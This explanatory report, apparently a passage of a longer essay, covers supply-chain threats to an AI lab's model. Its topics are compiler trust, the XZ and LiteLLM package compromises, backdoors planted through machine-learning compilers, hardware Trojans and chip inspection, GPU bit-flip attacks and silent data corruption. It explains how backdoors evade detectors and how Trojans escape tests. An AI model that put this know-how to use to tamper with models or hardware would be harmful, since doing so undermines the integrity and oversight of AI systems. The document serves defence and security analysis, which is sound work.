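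Another approach is to start with almost no inherited binary code. In bootstrapping, programmers start from a program small enough for a person to check by hand and use it to build a slightly more capable tool. They use that tool to build the next one, and so on until they have a modern compiler. In 2023 the GNU Guix project, which makes a Linux distribution, announced that it could build its packages from a starting program of 357 bytes. The process still relied on an existing operating system kernel and some existing software to run the steps, and somebody has to read the source at every stage, but nobody has to trust an old compiler binary without checking it. GNU Mes, a small compiler in this chain, is also the example Wheeler gives of his own method in real use.

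All this could help Fenwick with the compilers that built its operating system, but much less with Nvidia's software. Outsiders can't run Wheeler's test on Nvidia's compiler because Nvidia does not publish the source of some important parts. For simpler checks of closed software, Wheeler suggests that suppliers give the necessary information to a third party that both sides trust. This could work here too, though Fenwick is probably too small a customer to demand it.

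### What attackers have done

Most known supply-chain attacks have been simpler than Thompson's. In 2024 someone using the name Jia Tan planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. Tan had spent about two years doing useful work for the project and had become one of its maintainers. Tan hid most of the backdoor, which affected remote logins, in files that looked like test data, and put the script that activated it in the release archives but not in the public source repository.

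Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in March 2024 while measuring the speed of other software. He noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual, and traced the delay to XZ Utils. Most stable Linux distributions had not yet adopted the affected versions. Wheeler's method would not have helped, because the compilers had not been tampered with, and anyone who rebuilt XZ Utils from the release archive would have reproduced the backdoor. Comparing the archive with the public repository would have revealed the extra script, but few people made that comparison.

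Two attacks in 2026 reached AI software directly. LiteLLM is a free library that lets a program send requests to many companies' language models in the same way. On 24 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP uploaded two tampered versions of it to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). Five days earlier, the same group had compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that the attackers apparently used credentials stolen through Trivy to access LiteLLM's releases.

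Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, discovered the attack because his laptop froze. A timeline from FutureSearch (2026) shows that the second tampered version went online at 10:52. Six minutes later, another program on the laptop automatically downloaded it as a dependency. The malware started about 11,000 processes, and by 11:09 McMahon had forced the machine to restart. He investigated with an AI coding assistant and found that the public repository had no release matching the package.

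LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), estimate in *Security Townhall Updates* that the compromised packages were available for about 40 minutes. They were downloaded more than 40,000 times in that period, according to InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026). ITPro reports that the malicious code was not in the public source, so rebuilding the package from that source would have exposed it.

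LiteLLM responded by rebuilding its release process with isolated environments and stronger security gates, according to its *Security Update* (2026). But on 21 October an attacker released another malicious version. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) explains that the attacker used the accounts of three LiteLLM engineers, one to change the release process and start a release, another to approve it, and the third to delete the records. A rule that a second person must approve each release gives little protection if one intruder controls both people's accounts. One sign of the attack was in the build records, which gave the source repository as Berri-AI/litellm instead of BerriAI/litellm.

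Both versions of the attack could reach programs that never used LiteLLM. The October malware was in files that Python runs whenever it starts, a technique that *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) also analyses. The malware collected passwords, cloud logins and the credentials of AI coding tools. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen logins for access to AI models on Amazon's cloud.

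These attackers were after credentials and don't seem to have wanted to change what any model learned. But a stolen cloud login might let an intruder write to the disks that hold Wren's weights and so alter the model. The discoveries also involved a worrying amount of luck. Freund was measuring something else, and McMahon's laptop froze because the malware was badly written. A more careful attacker would have caused neither a delay nor a crash, and we can't tell how many such attacks have gone unnoticed.

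### Compilers for neural networks

Fenwick needs another kind of compiler to offer Wren to customers: a machine-learning compiler, which turns a trained model into a faster version for a particular chip. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack close to Thompson's idea. A tampered machine-learning compiler adds a backdoor as it translates the model, so neither the training data nor the saved weights contain any sign of it. In the researchers' tests, the backdoor worked every time and did not reduce the model's accuracy. They considered it generally intractable to detect from the compiled model unless the investigator already knew exactly what to look for.

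Later work showed that nobody has to tamper with the compiler. Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can affect the answer. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Machine-learning compilers merge and reorder operations to save time, which slightly changes a model's results.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, distinguish three standards that a compiler might meet. The strictest requires compilation to leave the model's scores unchanged on every possible input. The middle standard allows the scores to change but requires the model's top choice to stay the same on every input. The weakest requires the same top choice only on tested inputs. The researchers ran 100 inputs through three image models, using three common compilers on an Intel processor and an Nvidia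 GPU. The scores always shifted, by less than a millionth, but the top choice never changed. The compilers therefore met the weakest standard and failed the strictest, but testing a sample of inputs could not show that they met the middle one.

An attacker can use that uncertainty. Chen and colleagues acted as someone who publishes models for others to download. They prepared six image models so that the tiny rounding changes would have a large effect when a small pattern appeared in the picture. Before compilation, the pattern did nothing, and four backdoor detectors rated the models much like clean ones. After compilation with the official, unmodified compilers, the pattern produced the attacker's chosen answer in 96.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and setting. On ordinary pictures, the compiled and original models agreed at least 99.9% of the time.

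The attack also worked about 99% of the time on two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, when they sorted text into categories. Both are far smaller than a model like Wren, and choosing a category is much simpler than writing a program, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on Wren. The attacker also has to control the model's weights beforehand. Fenwick trains Wren itself, so an outsider would first need to tamper with Wren, but a firm that downloads a finished model could get one whose weights the attacker already controlled, as the experiment assumes.

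Testing a compiled model can miss a backdoor if the tester uses a different compiler or hardware from the one the attacker targeted. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues aimed the backdoor at a single compiler on a GPU. It worked 99.79% of the time there and about as often as random guessing in the five other combinations of compiler and hardware. Further training weakened the backdoor without removing it. On one model, the success rate fell from 100% to 24%, compared with 10% for a clean model.

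Chen and colleagues also searched 100 popular public models with no known tampering, and in 31 of them found patterns that made the compiled model change its answer. This is weaker evidence of danger, because the patterns were fairly large and the researchers searched for inputs on which the model's top two choices were almost tied, where a tiny change can tip the result. But it shows that the effect can occur even if no attacker has prepared the model.

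### Why training is harder to check

Several of the conditions that make Wheeler's method work for compilers are missing in training. To apply the method, Fenwick would treat the code and data as the source and the weights as the binary, train Wren a second time with different tools, and compare the resulting files.

Repeated training runs usually end with different weights, partly because thousands of processors add up their results in whatever order they finish, and the order affects the rounding. Each update builds on the previous one, so the differences can grow. If a difference of one ten-millionth grew by 1% at each step, it would reach 1 after about 1,620 steps, and large training runs take many more. (The growth rate is invented, and real differences don't grow so steadily.) Fenwick can therefore learn almost nothing from a mismatch between two runs. Engineers can force a fixed order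 of calculation, which usually slows training but would make repeating a run more useful as a check.

Using a different toolchain brings back the problem even then. Wheeler's method tolerates differences between compilers because they affect only the form of X, the intermediate compiler, and not what X does, so the differences disappear by the second step. In training, a different compiler or chip changes the arithmetic, and the changes remain in the weights. To get identical weights from two makes of chip, Fenwick would have to specify the order and rounding of every calculation and find chips of both makes that could follow this specification efficiently.

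Fenwick could accept weights that were close but not identical, but it would have to decide how large a difference to allow. Even a tiny difference could matter. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a change of less than a millionth in the early calculations was enough to activate a backdoor in a model prepared for the purpose. Fenwick could also compare how the two models behave, but it could test only a sample of inputs and might miss differences on the rest. Even from an exact match, Fenwick would learn less than it would with a compiler, because reading Wren's code and data doesn't reveal how Wren will behave.

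The honest-hardware assumption also becomes harder to satisfy. A tester can check a compiler on an old computer from another manufacturer, even if the job takes all week. But repeating Wren's training would take many modern accelerators, which only a few companies design. If Fenwick rented the same model of chip for both runs, a flaw in the design could affect both the same way.

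## Whether the chips can be trusted

Fenwick's training, like Wheeler's test, depends on hardware that follows instructions correctly, so Fenwick would like to check its accelerators too. Chips are harder to check than software. Anyone can copy a compiler's binary, compare it bit for bit with another copy, and replace it if something is wrong. An accelerator has billions of parts too small to see with an ordinary microscope. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that nobody can patch or remove a malicious circuit after the chip is manufactured.

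A hardware Trojan usually has two parts, a trigger and an effect. The trigger activates the Trojan when a condition is met, such as a particular number passing through the chip. The effect might be to leak a secret key, give a program access it shouldn't have, or change the result of a calculation. Some Trojans have no trigger and are always active. These require fewer changes to the chip, but the attacker has to choose an effect that people won't notice in everyday use.

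### Where someone could alter a chip

Engineers write most of a chip's design in a language that looks like program code. Design software then turns this into a layout, a file that gives the shape and position of every transistor and wire. Design software that someone had tampered with could add a circuit the engineers never wrote, much as Thompson's compiler added a password to the login program. Designers also license ready-made blocks from other firms, such as memory controllers, and may not be able to inspect everything inside them.

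The designer sends the finished layout to a factory, which makes a set of masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. According to Dorschel and colleagues, someone could change the layout at this point by intercepting the file on its way or breaking into the factory's storage, or a single employee with access could edit it. The rest of the staff could then make masks and chips from the altered file without knowing it had been changed.

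Packaging, shipping and firmware updates give other people a chance to interfere later. An inspector who compares a chip with its design will catch only some of these changes:

| Stage | What someone could change | Would a comparison with the design reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Design files | Add a circuit, directly or through the design software | No, because the design contains it too |
| Licensed blocks | Add a circuit inside a block | No, for the same reason |
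| Fabrication | Alter the layout, masks or materials | Often, if the change is visible |
| Packaging | Add or swap a part beside the processor | Only if the inspector examines the whole package |
| Shipping | Swap a chip or add a part to the server | Only on a machine that the attacker reached |
| Firmware | Replace the software stored in the device | No, because the circuits stay the same |

Many chips accept only firmware that carries the manufacturer's digital signature, so an intruder can't simply install their own. But circuits in the chip verify the signature, and a Trojan in those circuits could let unauthorized firmware through.

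### Trojans that ordinary tests miss

Manufacturers test chips before selling them, mostly by feeding in known inputs and checking the outputs. These functional tests are good at finding accidental faults, such as a broken wire, but much worse at finding a Trojan, because the attacker can choose a trigger that the tests are unlikely to include. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a machine that tried a billion numbers every second would need about 585 years to get through all $2^{64}$ possibilities. The trigger could also be a sequence of several numbers, which would take far longer to find.

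*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed that a Trojan may need no extra circuitry. Factories add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to parts of the silicon to control how those parts conduct electricity. By changing the dopants in a few transistors, a factory could make part of a circuit give the same output whatever its input. The shapes of the transistors and wires would stay the same, so ordinary pictures of the chip would still match the layout.

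The researchers applied this idea to Intel's design for a random number generator, which programs use to create secret keys. Without tampering, an attacker trying to guess the generator's output faces about $2^{128}$ possibilities, far too many to try. The Trojan fixed most of the generator's internal bits, which could leave only $2^{32}$ possibilities, or about 4.3 billion, few enough for a computer to try quickly. The output still passed a standard set of statistical tests for randomness, because the generator produces it by encrypting its internal values. The altered design also passed the generator's built-in self-test, because the researchers had picked fixed values that gave the expected answer. They worked from Intel's published description and did not manufacture an altered processor.

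In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) manufactured their Trojan as part of a small open-source processor. Its trigger is a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. The capacitor gains a little charge each time a nearby wire switches and slowly leaks it the rest of the time. When it holds enough charge, it flips a stored bit that controls whether the running program has full privileges. The Trojan can be as small as one logic gate, the simplest kind of circuit on a chip.

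A made-up example shows why normal use doesn't activate the Trojan. Suppose each switch of the wire adds one unit of charge and the Trojan activates at five. If the wire switches fast enough that only 10% of the charge leaks away between switches, the charge passes five on the seventh switch. If the wire switches less often and half the charge leaks away each time, the charge never rises above two, however long the program runs. The attacker picks a wire that rarely switches in normal programs, then writes a program that switches it rapidly. None of the ordinary benchmark programs the researchers ran activated the Trojan. Even an engineer who had the altered layout might miss the Trojan in simulation, because most simulations treat a chip as a pattern of zeros and ones and ignore how charge builds up.

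### Measuring power and timing

A Trojan uses electricity, and it may slow signals in the wires it connects to. Testers can therefore look for one by comparing a chip's power use and timing with those of a chip they know to be clean.

Trojans are hard to detect by measuring power use, mainly because no two chips are quite alike. If power use varies by 2% among good chips, for example, a Trojan that adds a millionth to the total will not stand out. Repeating measurements averages out instrument errors but not real differences between chips. Measuring one small region at a time helps, because the Trojan then accounts for a larger share of the power measured. Testers also need a clean chip for comparison, which they may not be able to get if the factory altered the masks.

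Dorschel and colleagues still recommend routine electrical and functional tests, since these are fairly cheap and don't damage the chip. But they think the tests provide limited assurance, because an attacker can design a trigger so rare that no realistic amount of testing would activate it.

### Comparing pictures with the design

A more direct check is to open a chip and compare its circuits with the layout. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* on chips from four manufacturing generations, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm). According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the team used chemical and mechanical methods to expose the lowest layers of each chip, then took several thousand pictures with a scanning electron microscope. These layers contain standard cells, small ready-made logic circuits that designers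 use to build most of a chip. An algorithm checked whether each cell in the pictures matched the one in the layout.

The researchers couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, so Thorben Moos, who had designed the chips during his doctoral research, made small changes to the design files instead. This produced the same kind of mismatch between chip and file that a Trojan would. The people searching for the changes didn't know what he had altered or where.

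They found 37 of the 40 changes, including all those on the three older generations, and missed three on the 28 nm chip. The algorithm also wrongly flagged about 500 of the more than 1.5 million cells it examined, or about one in 3,000.

The total of 37 makes the method look better on the newest chip than it was. In 24 of the 40 changes, Moos had swapped one working cell for another, with six swaps on each chip. Dorschel and colleagues give the results for these swaps and compare them with the results of a newer method of their own:

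| Chip | Swaps found, 2023 | False alarms, 2023 | Swaps found, 2026 | False alarms, 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The original method missed half the swaps on the 28 nm chip, and more than two-thirds of its false alarms came from that chip. Ruhr University Bochum reported that a speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells on this chip, and the team hoped that a clean room and a better microscope would help. Dorschel and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, re-examined the images to check whether image quality was the problem.

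They reduced each type of cell to the positions of its vias, vertical connections that appear in the pictures as bright dots. They combined up to 50 examples of each type, which removed most of the dirt and blur. They then lined up pairs of cells that have the same width but do different things, and calculated what share of the dots matched. If 12 positions match and four dots have no partner, for example, the score is 12/16, or 0.75. A score of 1 means the two patterns are identical.

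The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three older chips and 0.5 on the 28 nm chip. Five pairs of cells on the 28 nm chip scored 1, as did one pair each on the 40 nm and 90 nm chips. Most of the closest pairs were opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and a cell that reverses it. So image quality was only part of the problem. A cleaner picture taken the same way would not help an inspector tell these cells apart by their vias, because the vias are in the same places.

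The newer method found every one of Moos's swaps, but it would fail if an attacker swapped cells from one of the identical pairs. To see how much harm this could do, Dorschel and colleagues altered designs for Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in the 28 nm version, or three in a 65 nm version, made the processor treat every program as having full privileges. They didn't manufacture either altered design. This Trojan has no trigger, so a program that tried to do something forbidden and succeeded would expose it. An attacker who wanted to add a trigger would have to swap many more cells.

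Designers can defend against this attack by avoiding cells that look alike. When the researchers excluded nine types of cell from their 28 nm design, the chip's area, timing and power use each changed by less than 0.05%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would look different from the cell it replaced.

It is hard to know how these findings apply to the accelerators that Fenwick rents. Manufacturers make leading AI chips with processes several generations newer than 28 nm, and there seems to be no comparable public test on such a process. Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become even harder to tell apart as they shrink, but they base this on only four sets of cells, one of them at 28 nm. The number of cells is also a problem. At the 2023 study's average rate of false alarms, an accelerator with three billion cells, probably a low guess for a large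 one, would have a million suspicious cells to check.

These pictures would not reveal a dopant-level Trojan either. Some microscope techniques show differences in dopants, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that imaging a whole chip this way would be costly and difficult.

### What a buyer can do without the design

An inspector needs the chip's layout to make any of these comparisons. Fenwick does not have the layout of Nvidia's chips, and neither does the company that rents them out. They could photograph two accelerators and look for differences, which might expose a chip altered individually. But if the factory had used altered masks, both chips would contain the Trojan and the photographs would match.

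A well-funded buyer could try to work out the whole circuit from pictures, but it would then have to decide which parts belonged there. Commercial chips contain undocumented features and circuits for factory testing, and the buyer may not be able to tell a circuit that reads out memory during tests from one that leaks memory to an attacker. Most buyers also can't make the designer avoid the cells that look alike, though a very large customer might.

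Nvidia could let an independent laboratory compare chips with the layout for its customers, much as Wheeler suggested for closed software. This would give customers some protection against a dishonest factory. They would still have to trust Nvidia's design, since a Trojan in the layout would also be in the chip, and the two would match.

### What a sample can show

An inspector who exposes a chip's lowest layers for the microscope destroys it, so a data centre can inspect only a sample of its chips this way. If a fraction $p$ of the chips contain a Trojan and the inspector picks $n$ of them at random, the chance of picking at least one altered chip is about

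$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose a data centre has bought 100,000 accelerators and someone has altered 1% of them. If an inspector picks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the 300 chips would cost $9 million, or 0.3% of the $3 billion order.

If the attacker has altered only eight of the 100,000 accelerators, enough to fill one typical server, the inspector would find at least one of them in the same sample only about 2.4% of the time. To raise that to 95%, the inspector would have to destroy about 31,000 accelerators, nearly a third of the order.

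These figures assume that the inspector always recognises an altered chip. If the inspector recognised one only half the time, the 95% in the first case would fall to about 78%. Even that could be too optimistic, because an attacker would probably make the same change to every chip, and if the microscope can't show that change, inspecting more chips won't help.

Inspection therefore handles mass tampering better than targeted tampering. If someone adds a Trojan to the masks, every chip the factory prints from them has it, so an inspector who can recognise it needs to open only one. If someone swaps a few parts in a warehouse, a sample is much less likely to include them, and it can't include them if the inspector took it before the chips left the factory. A few altered chips could be enough for some purposes, such as leaking Wren's weights from one server that holds a complete copy.

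### Documented and disputed cases

The best-documented case of tampering in transit is the work of the US National Security Agency (NSA). In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 internal NSA newsletter that Edward Snowden had leaked. In it, an NSA manager described how staff intercepted network equipment on its way to chosen targets, installed hidden surveillance devices, repacked it and sent it on. One photograph showed people opening a box marked with the name of the American manufacturer Cisco, whose chief executive later wrote to President Obama to object.

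This was targeted tampering, which sampling handles badly. The agency's staff added something to finished equipment, so they did not need a factory's help. How common such operations are is unclear. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of implants, but that figure includes software implants, which may have been the majority.

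The most famous accusation against a manufacturer's supply chain is much less certain. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had hidden tiny chips on server circuit boards made for Supermicro, an American company, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied this in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials from Apple and Amazon. An outside firm hired by Supermicro examined its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a further article in 2021, which Supermicro also disputed.

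Nobody has publicly produced one of the boards. That counts against the story, because if it were true, thousands of machines might have contained the extra chip, and many people had a strong reason to look for it. But the kind of attack Bloomberg described is possible. In 2019 the security researcher Monta Elkins took control of a Cisco firewall by adding a cheap chip to it, using tools that cost less than $200.

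There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a factory secretly adding a Trojan to a commercial chip. This is only slightly reassuring, because such a Trojan could easily go unnoticed, and national security experts told RAND that the great majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

A better reason to think chip Trojans are rare is that attackers usually have easier options. An attacker has to plan a chip Trojan long before the chip goes on sale and can't easily change it afterwards. A factory that took part would also risk its whole business. The criminals who attacked LiteLLM didn't need to tamper with any hardware. Fenwick should probably worry about its Python packages first, but a laboratory whose model matters to a rival government has more reason to worry about its chips.

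### Rules and recommendations for AI data centres

RAND sets out five security levels for organisations that want to prevent the theft of model weights. An organisation at level 1 can stop most amateurs. At level 3 it can stop criminal syndicates and its own disgruntled employees, and at level 5 it can stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Higher levels require more of the hardware. At level 2, the organisation reviews its suppliers' security. By level 3, it considers security when buying hardware and monitors its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. At level 4, someone must audit the source code of its hardware and confirm that the hardware is secure.

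RAND based the levels partly on interviews with 32 experts, who largely agreed about ordinary hacking but gave widely varying answers about supply-chain attacks. Its advice on hardware therefore has less expert agreement behind it than its advice on, for example, passwords. Some of the measures would also protect a model's integrity, but an organisation could reach a high level without checking whether its chips calculate correctly.

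The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, named after RAND's fifth level, also covers integrity. The preliminary draft, published in March 2026, is meant to protect against attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It would require a laboratory to negotiate with chipmakers before they finish a design, because no one can add security features to the silicon later. The laboratory would also use more than one supplier where it could, pass its security requirements down to subcontractors, and keep a list of suppliers with the risk each one poses. It would inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests.

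The laboratory would also test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. Staff would check that each one keeps the host computer out of its protected memory, rejects unsigned firmware and produces valid attestations, which are signed statements about the software it is running. This should catch chips whose security features are missing or broken. A chip with a Trojan like A2 would probably still pass these functional tests, because it works correctly until the Trojan is triggered.

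The draft appears to take this gap seriously, warning that someone who can alter a chip during manufacture can bypass every other security mechanism. It suggests that the US government's Trusted Foundry programme, which approves manufacturers for sensitive work, could help with some components, but private companies can use it only if they have government contracts. The draft also leaves open whether accelerators with all the required features will be available in time. The group behind it wants laboratories to be able to reach the fifth level by 2028 or 2029. SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* acknowledges that the best current practice falls short, and that laboratories will probably start to automate AI research before they reach that level.

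The US standards agency NIST is also working on guidance for AI data centres. In July 2026 it published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), and invited comments until 25 September. The draft covers the computing environment, including threats to a server's firmware and its management computer. It leaves the supply chain, staff, buildings and power to a related project. A data centre operator could follow all of the draft's advice without checking who made its chips or who handled them on the way.

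That question matters partly because many of the parts around an accelerator come from China, even when an American company designed the accelerator and a Taiwanese one made it. China produces more than half of the world's printed circuit boards. The Chinese companies InnoLight and Eoptolink are among the largest makers of optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light so that data can travel between racks. A transceiver has its own firmware and carries some of the traffic in a training run, so tampering with one could matter more than tampering with a backup battery. A part's country of origin is only a rough guide to the danger, though, since the box in the NSA photograph came from an American company and the people who opened it worked for the American government.

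Most of this advice is voluntary. RAND describes its levels as information for security teams, not a standard that organisations must meet. The SL5 draft binds only those who choose to adopt it. Guo and Tomlinson say that organisations outside government may use their draft voluntarily. The guidance on AI supply chains that the NSA and allied agencies issued in March 2026 is also advisory.

Binding rules cover some government purchases. A 2018 law stops US federal agencies from buying certain equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and generally from signing contracts with companies that rely on it. From December 2027, another law will stop agencies from buying many products that contain chips from SMIC or from the Chinese memory makers YMTC and CXMT. A private laboratory without federal contracts is mostly outside these laws. Fenwick can ask its data-centre operator where the servers came from and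 who inspected them, but neither law requires the operator to find out.

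## What a tampered or faulty chip could do to an AI model

If one of the accelerators that Fenwick rents contained a Trojan, it might send Wren's weights to somebody else, spoil Wren's answers, or make Wren get one particular kind of input wrong. The most worrying possibility for initial control is that it might give Wren a broad new goal, which Wren would pursue across many tasks. An attacker needs to know much more about a model to cause a chosen error or a new goal than to steal or sabotage the model, and there is less evidence that anyone can cause such errors or goals through a chip.

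| Effect | What an attacker must know about the model | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Copying secrets out | Where the weights sit in memory | Shown on real machines |
| Degrading results | Little more than that | Shown on real machines, by attack and by accident |
| A chosen error on a chosen input | Which weights affect that input | Shown on small image models |
| A broad new goal | Which changes to the weights would produce it | Not shown. Plausible if the chip gives someone access, speculative if the chip has to do it alone |

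### Copying the model

An accelerator must hold Wren's weights to run it, so a tampered one can copy them for a thief without interpreting them. Smith and Ingram describe research on the Hermes attack, which doesn't need a Trojan: someone with physical access to a machine extracts an entire neural network from the unencrypted traffic to and from the GPU.

Getting the copy out of the building may be harder. If Wren has eight billion weights and each takes up two bytes, the file is 16 gigabytes. A hidden channel that sends one megabit per second would need about 36 hours to send it, and longer for a larger model. Someone watching the network might notice the transfer.

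A thief with a copy of Wren can also experiment on it in private to learn which weights to alter, and the more ambitious attacks depend on that knowledge.

### Breaking the model

Computers often store weights in a 16-bit format called FP16. One bit gives the sign $s$, five give the exponent $e$, and ten give the fraction $f$. For ordinary values, the number is

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{e-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{f}{1024}\right)$$

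The number 0.5 has a sign and fraction of 0 and an exponent of 14, or 01110 in binary. If the first of those five bits flips, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and 0.5 turns into $2^{15}$, which is 32,768. If the last bit of the fraction flips instead, 0.5 turns into about 0.5005.

The larger change usually wrecks a model because the network calculates each intermediate result by adding up many products of weights and inputs, and one huge product can swamp the rest. Suppose a thousand products each lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so their total can't exceed 100. If one weight becomes 32,768 and its input is 0.1, that product alone is about 3,277, and the other 999 hardly matter. The next layer then uses the distorted result in its own sums, and the damage can spread to almost every answer.

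Even with a different goal, Wren would still have to understand requests and write working code, and those abilities depend on the same sums. A huge, arbitrary change to one weight tends to destroy those abilities along with Wren's aims. To redirect Wren, an attacker would need to find changes that affect its aims but leave nearly everything else working.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped bits like these on a real GPU that nobody had tampered with. They used Rowhammer, an attack that exploits a physical weakness in ordinary memory chips. The memory stores bits as electric charge in closely packed rows, and a program that accesses some rows very rapidly can disturb the charge in nearby rows, changing data it has no permission to write.

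Researchers produced eight bit flips on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. Two of the flips could hit the top exponent bit of a model weight stored in FP16, a 16-bit number format. Either one alone cut the average accuracy of five image-recognition models from 71% to under 0.1%. The two flips they tested in the fraction bits lowered the average by only about 0.02 percentage points.

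These are worst cases, because the researchers tried each flip on 50 different weights and reported the most damaging result. But for one of the exponent flips, eight attempts were enough to destroy almost all the accuracy. The researchers also assume that the attacker shares a GPU with the victim and that error correction is off. Error correction stores extra bits so the memory can repair a single flip in a small block of data and detect two.

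Nvidia recommends error correction as the main defence, but later work by some of the same researchers makes it look much weaker. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) got about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000 with error correction off, compared with 16 in the earlier attack. On a related card, the A5000, they got about 377,000. With that many flips, two or three sometimes land in the same block. With error correction on, they could still crash the A6000 about once an hour, and some triple flips changed data without warning.

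All four cards in the newer study use GDDR6 memory. Leading AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory instead, and the evidence there is thinner. *GPUHammer* found no flips on Nvidia's A100, a data-centre accelerator with high-bandwidth memory, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this memory resists the attack or its built-in error correction had hidden the flips. Fenwick would also be safer from this kind of attack if it rented whole accelerators, because strangers' programs wouldn't share the same memory.

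An attacker who flips a single chosen bit can also bring language models' scores on two standard tests close to random guessing, according to *SBFA* (2025). The damage isn't always obvious to a user. In *SilentStriker* (2025), 50 flips reduced the accuracy of QwQ-32B, a language model with roughly 32 billion weights, to below 10% on various tests while its text stayed fluent.

### Faults that nobody intended

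Chips can also go wrong without an attacker. In silent data corruption, a defective chip produces a wrong result without signaling an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two rates that developers reported in 2024. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days to silent corruption while training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Both figures depend on someone noticing the problem, so the true rates may be higher.

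To test how these faults affect a model, Ma and colleagues used 15 faulty servers that a cloud provider had taken out of service. They paired each with a healthy server and trained the same model on both, with the same data and a fixed order of calculation. The healthy servers all produced identical results, so any difference within a pair had to come from the faults.

In one part of the calculation, the worst of the 15 servers got 2.9% of the values wrong, while 13 got fewer than two in 100,000 wrong, and some of those made no errors. The researchers then measured the effect on the gradient, the set of slopes that the training program uses to update the weights. Even in the worst step on the worst server, the error was only 5.1% of the gradient's size.

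In that test, Ma and colleagues copied the healthy server's weights to the faulty one after every step. When they let the errors build up instead, the faulty servers' weights moved steadily away from the healthy ones, although the loss looked almost identical. One faulty server matched its healthy partner for 450 steps and then began to drift quickly. Most servers drifted at similar speeds despite very different error rates. The researchers infer that the faults mainly trigger the divergence and that training itself then widens it.

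Drifted weights don't necessarily make a model worse. The researchers also further trained Mistral-7B, a finished language model, on sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's. On one question set, CosmosQA, these models typically gave different answers from the healthy server's model on about 5% or 6% of questions, slightly less than the 6.7% that changed when the training data was shuffled differently on a healthy server. But one faulty server produced a model that scored zero on CosmosQA, because its loss jumped near the end of training and had no time to recover.

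More recent experiments inject faults on purpose, which gives cleaner comparisons but may not match what real defects do. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) reports sudden jumps in the loss and lasting differences in the weights of models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Repeating the latest training step whenever an update looked suspicious limited the harm. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of a fault while the model processes text depends heavily on where the fault occurs. The most persistent damage came from faults in the calculation that sets how much attention the model pays to each earlier word. The paper's protections added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time.

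Accidental errors aren't directed at a particular goal, so they are much more likely to leave Fenwick with a slightly different or broken Wren than with one that has a new aim. But they make tampering harder to recognise, because small deliberate errors could look like an ordinary defect. One remedy Ma and colleagues suggest is to have a spare group of machines repeat part of each training step and have the program compare the results. This would help catch accidental errors, and it would also expose a tampered chip as long as the spare machines don't have the same Trojan and the Trojan is active during the comparison.

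### Causing a chosen error

A Trojan has to change the right weights at the right moment to make a model misread one kind of input. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evil from Within* that the model usually doesn't exist yet when a factory makes the chip, so they divided the attack into two parts. The Trojan built into the chip is a circuit that can swap incoming weights for others but has no replacements loaded yet. After someone puts a model on the chip, the attacker obtains a copy of the model, works out which few weights to change, and loads the new values.

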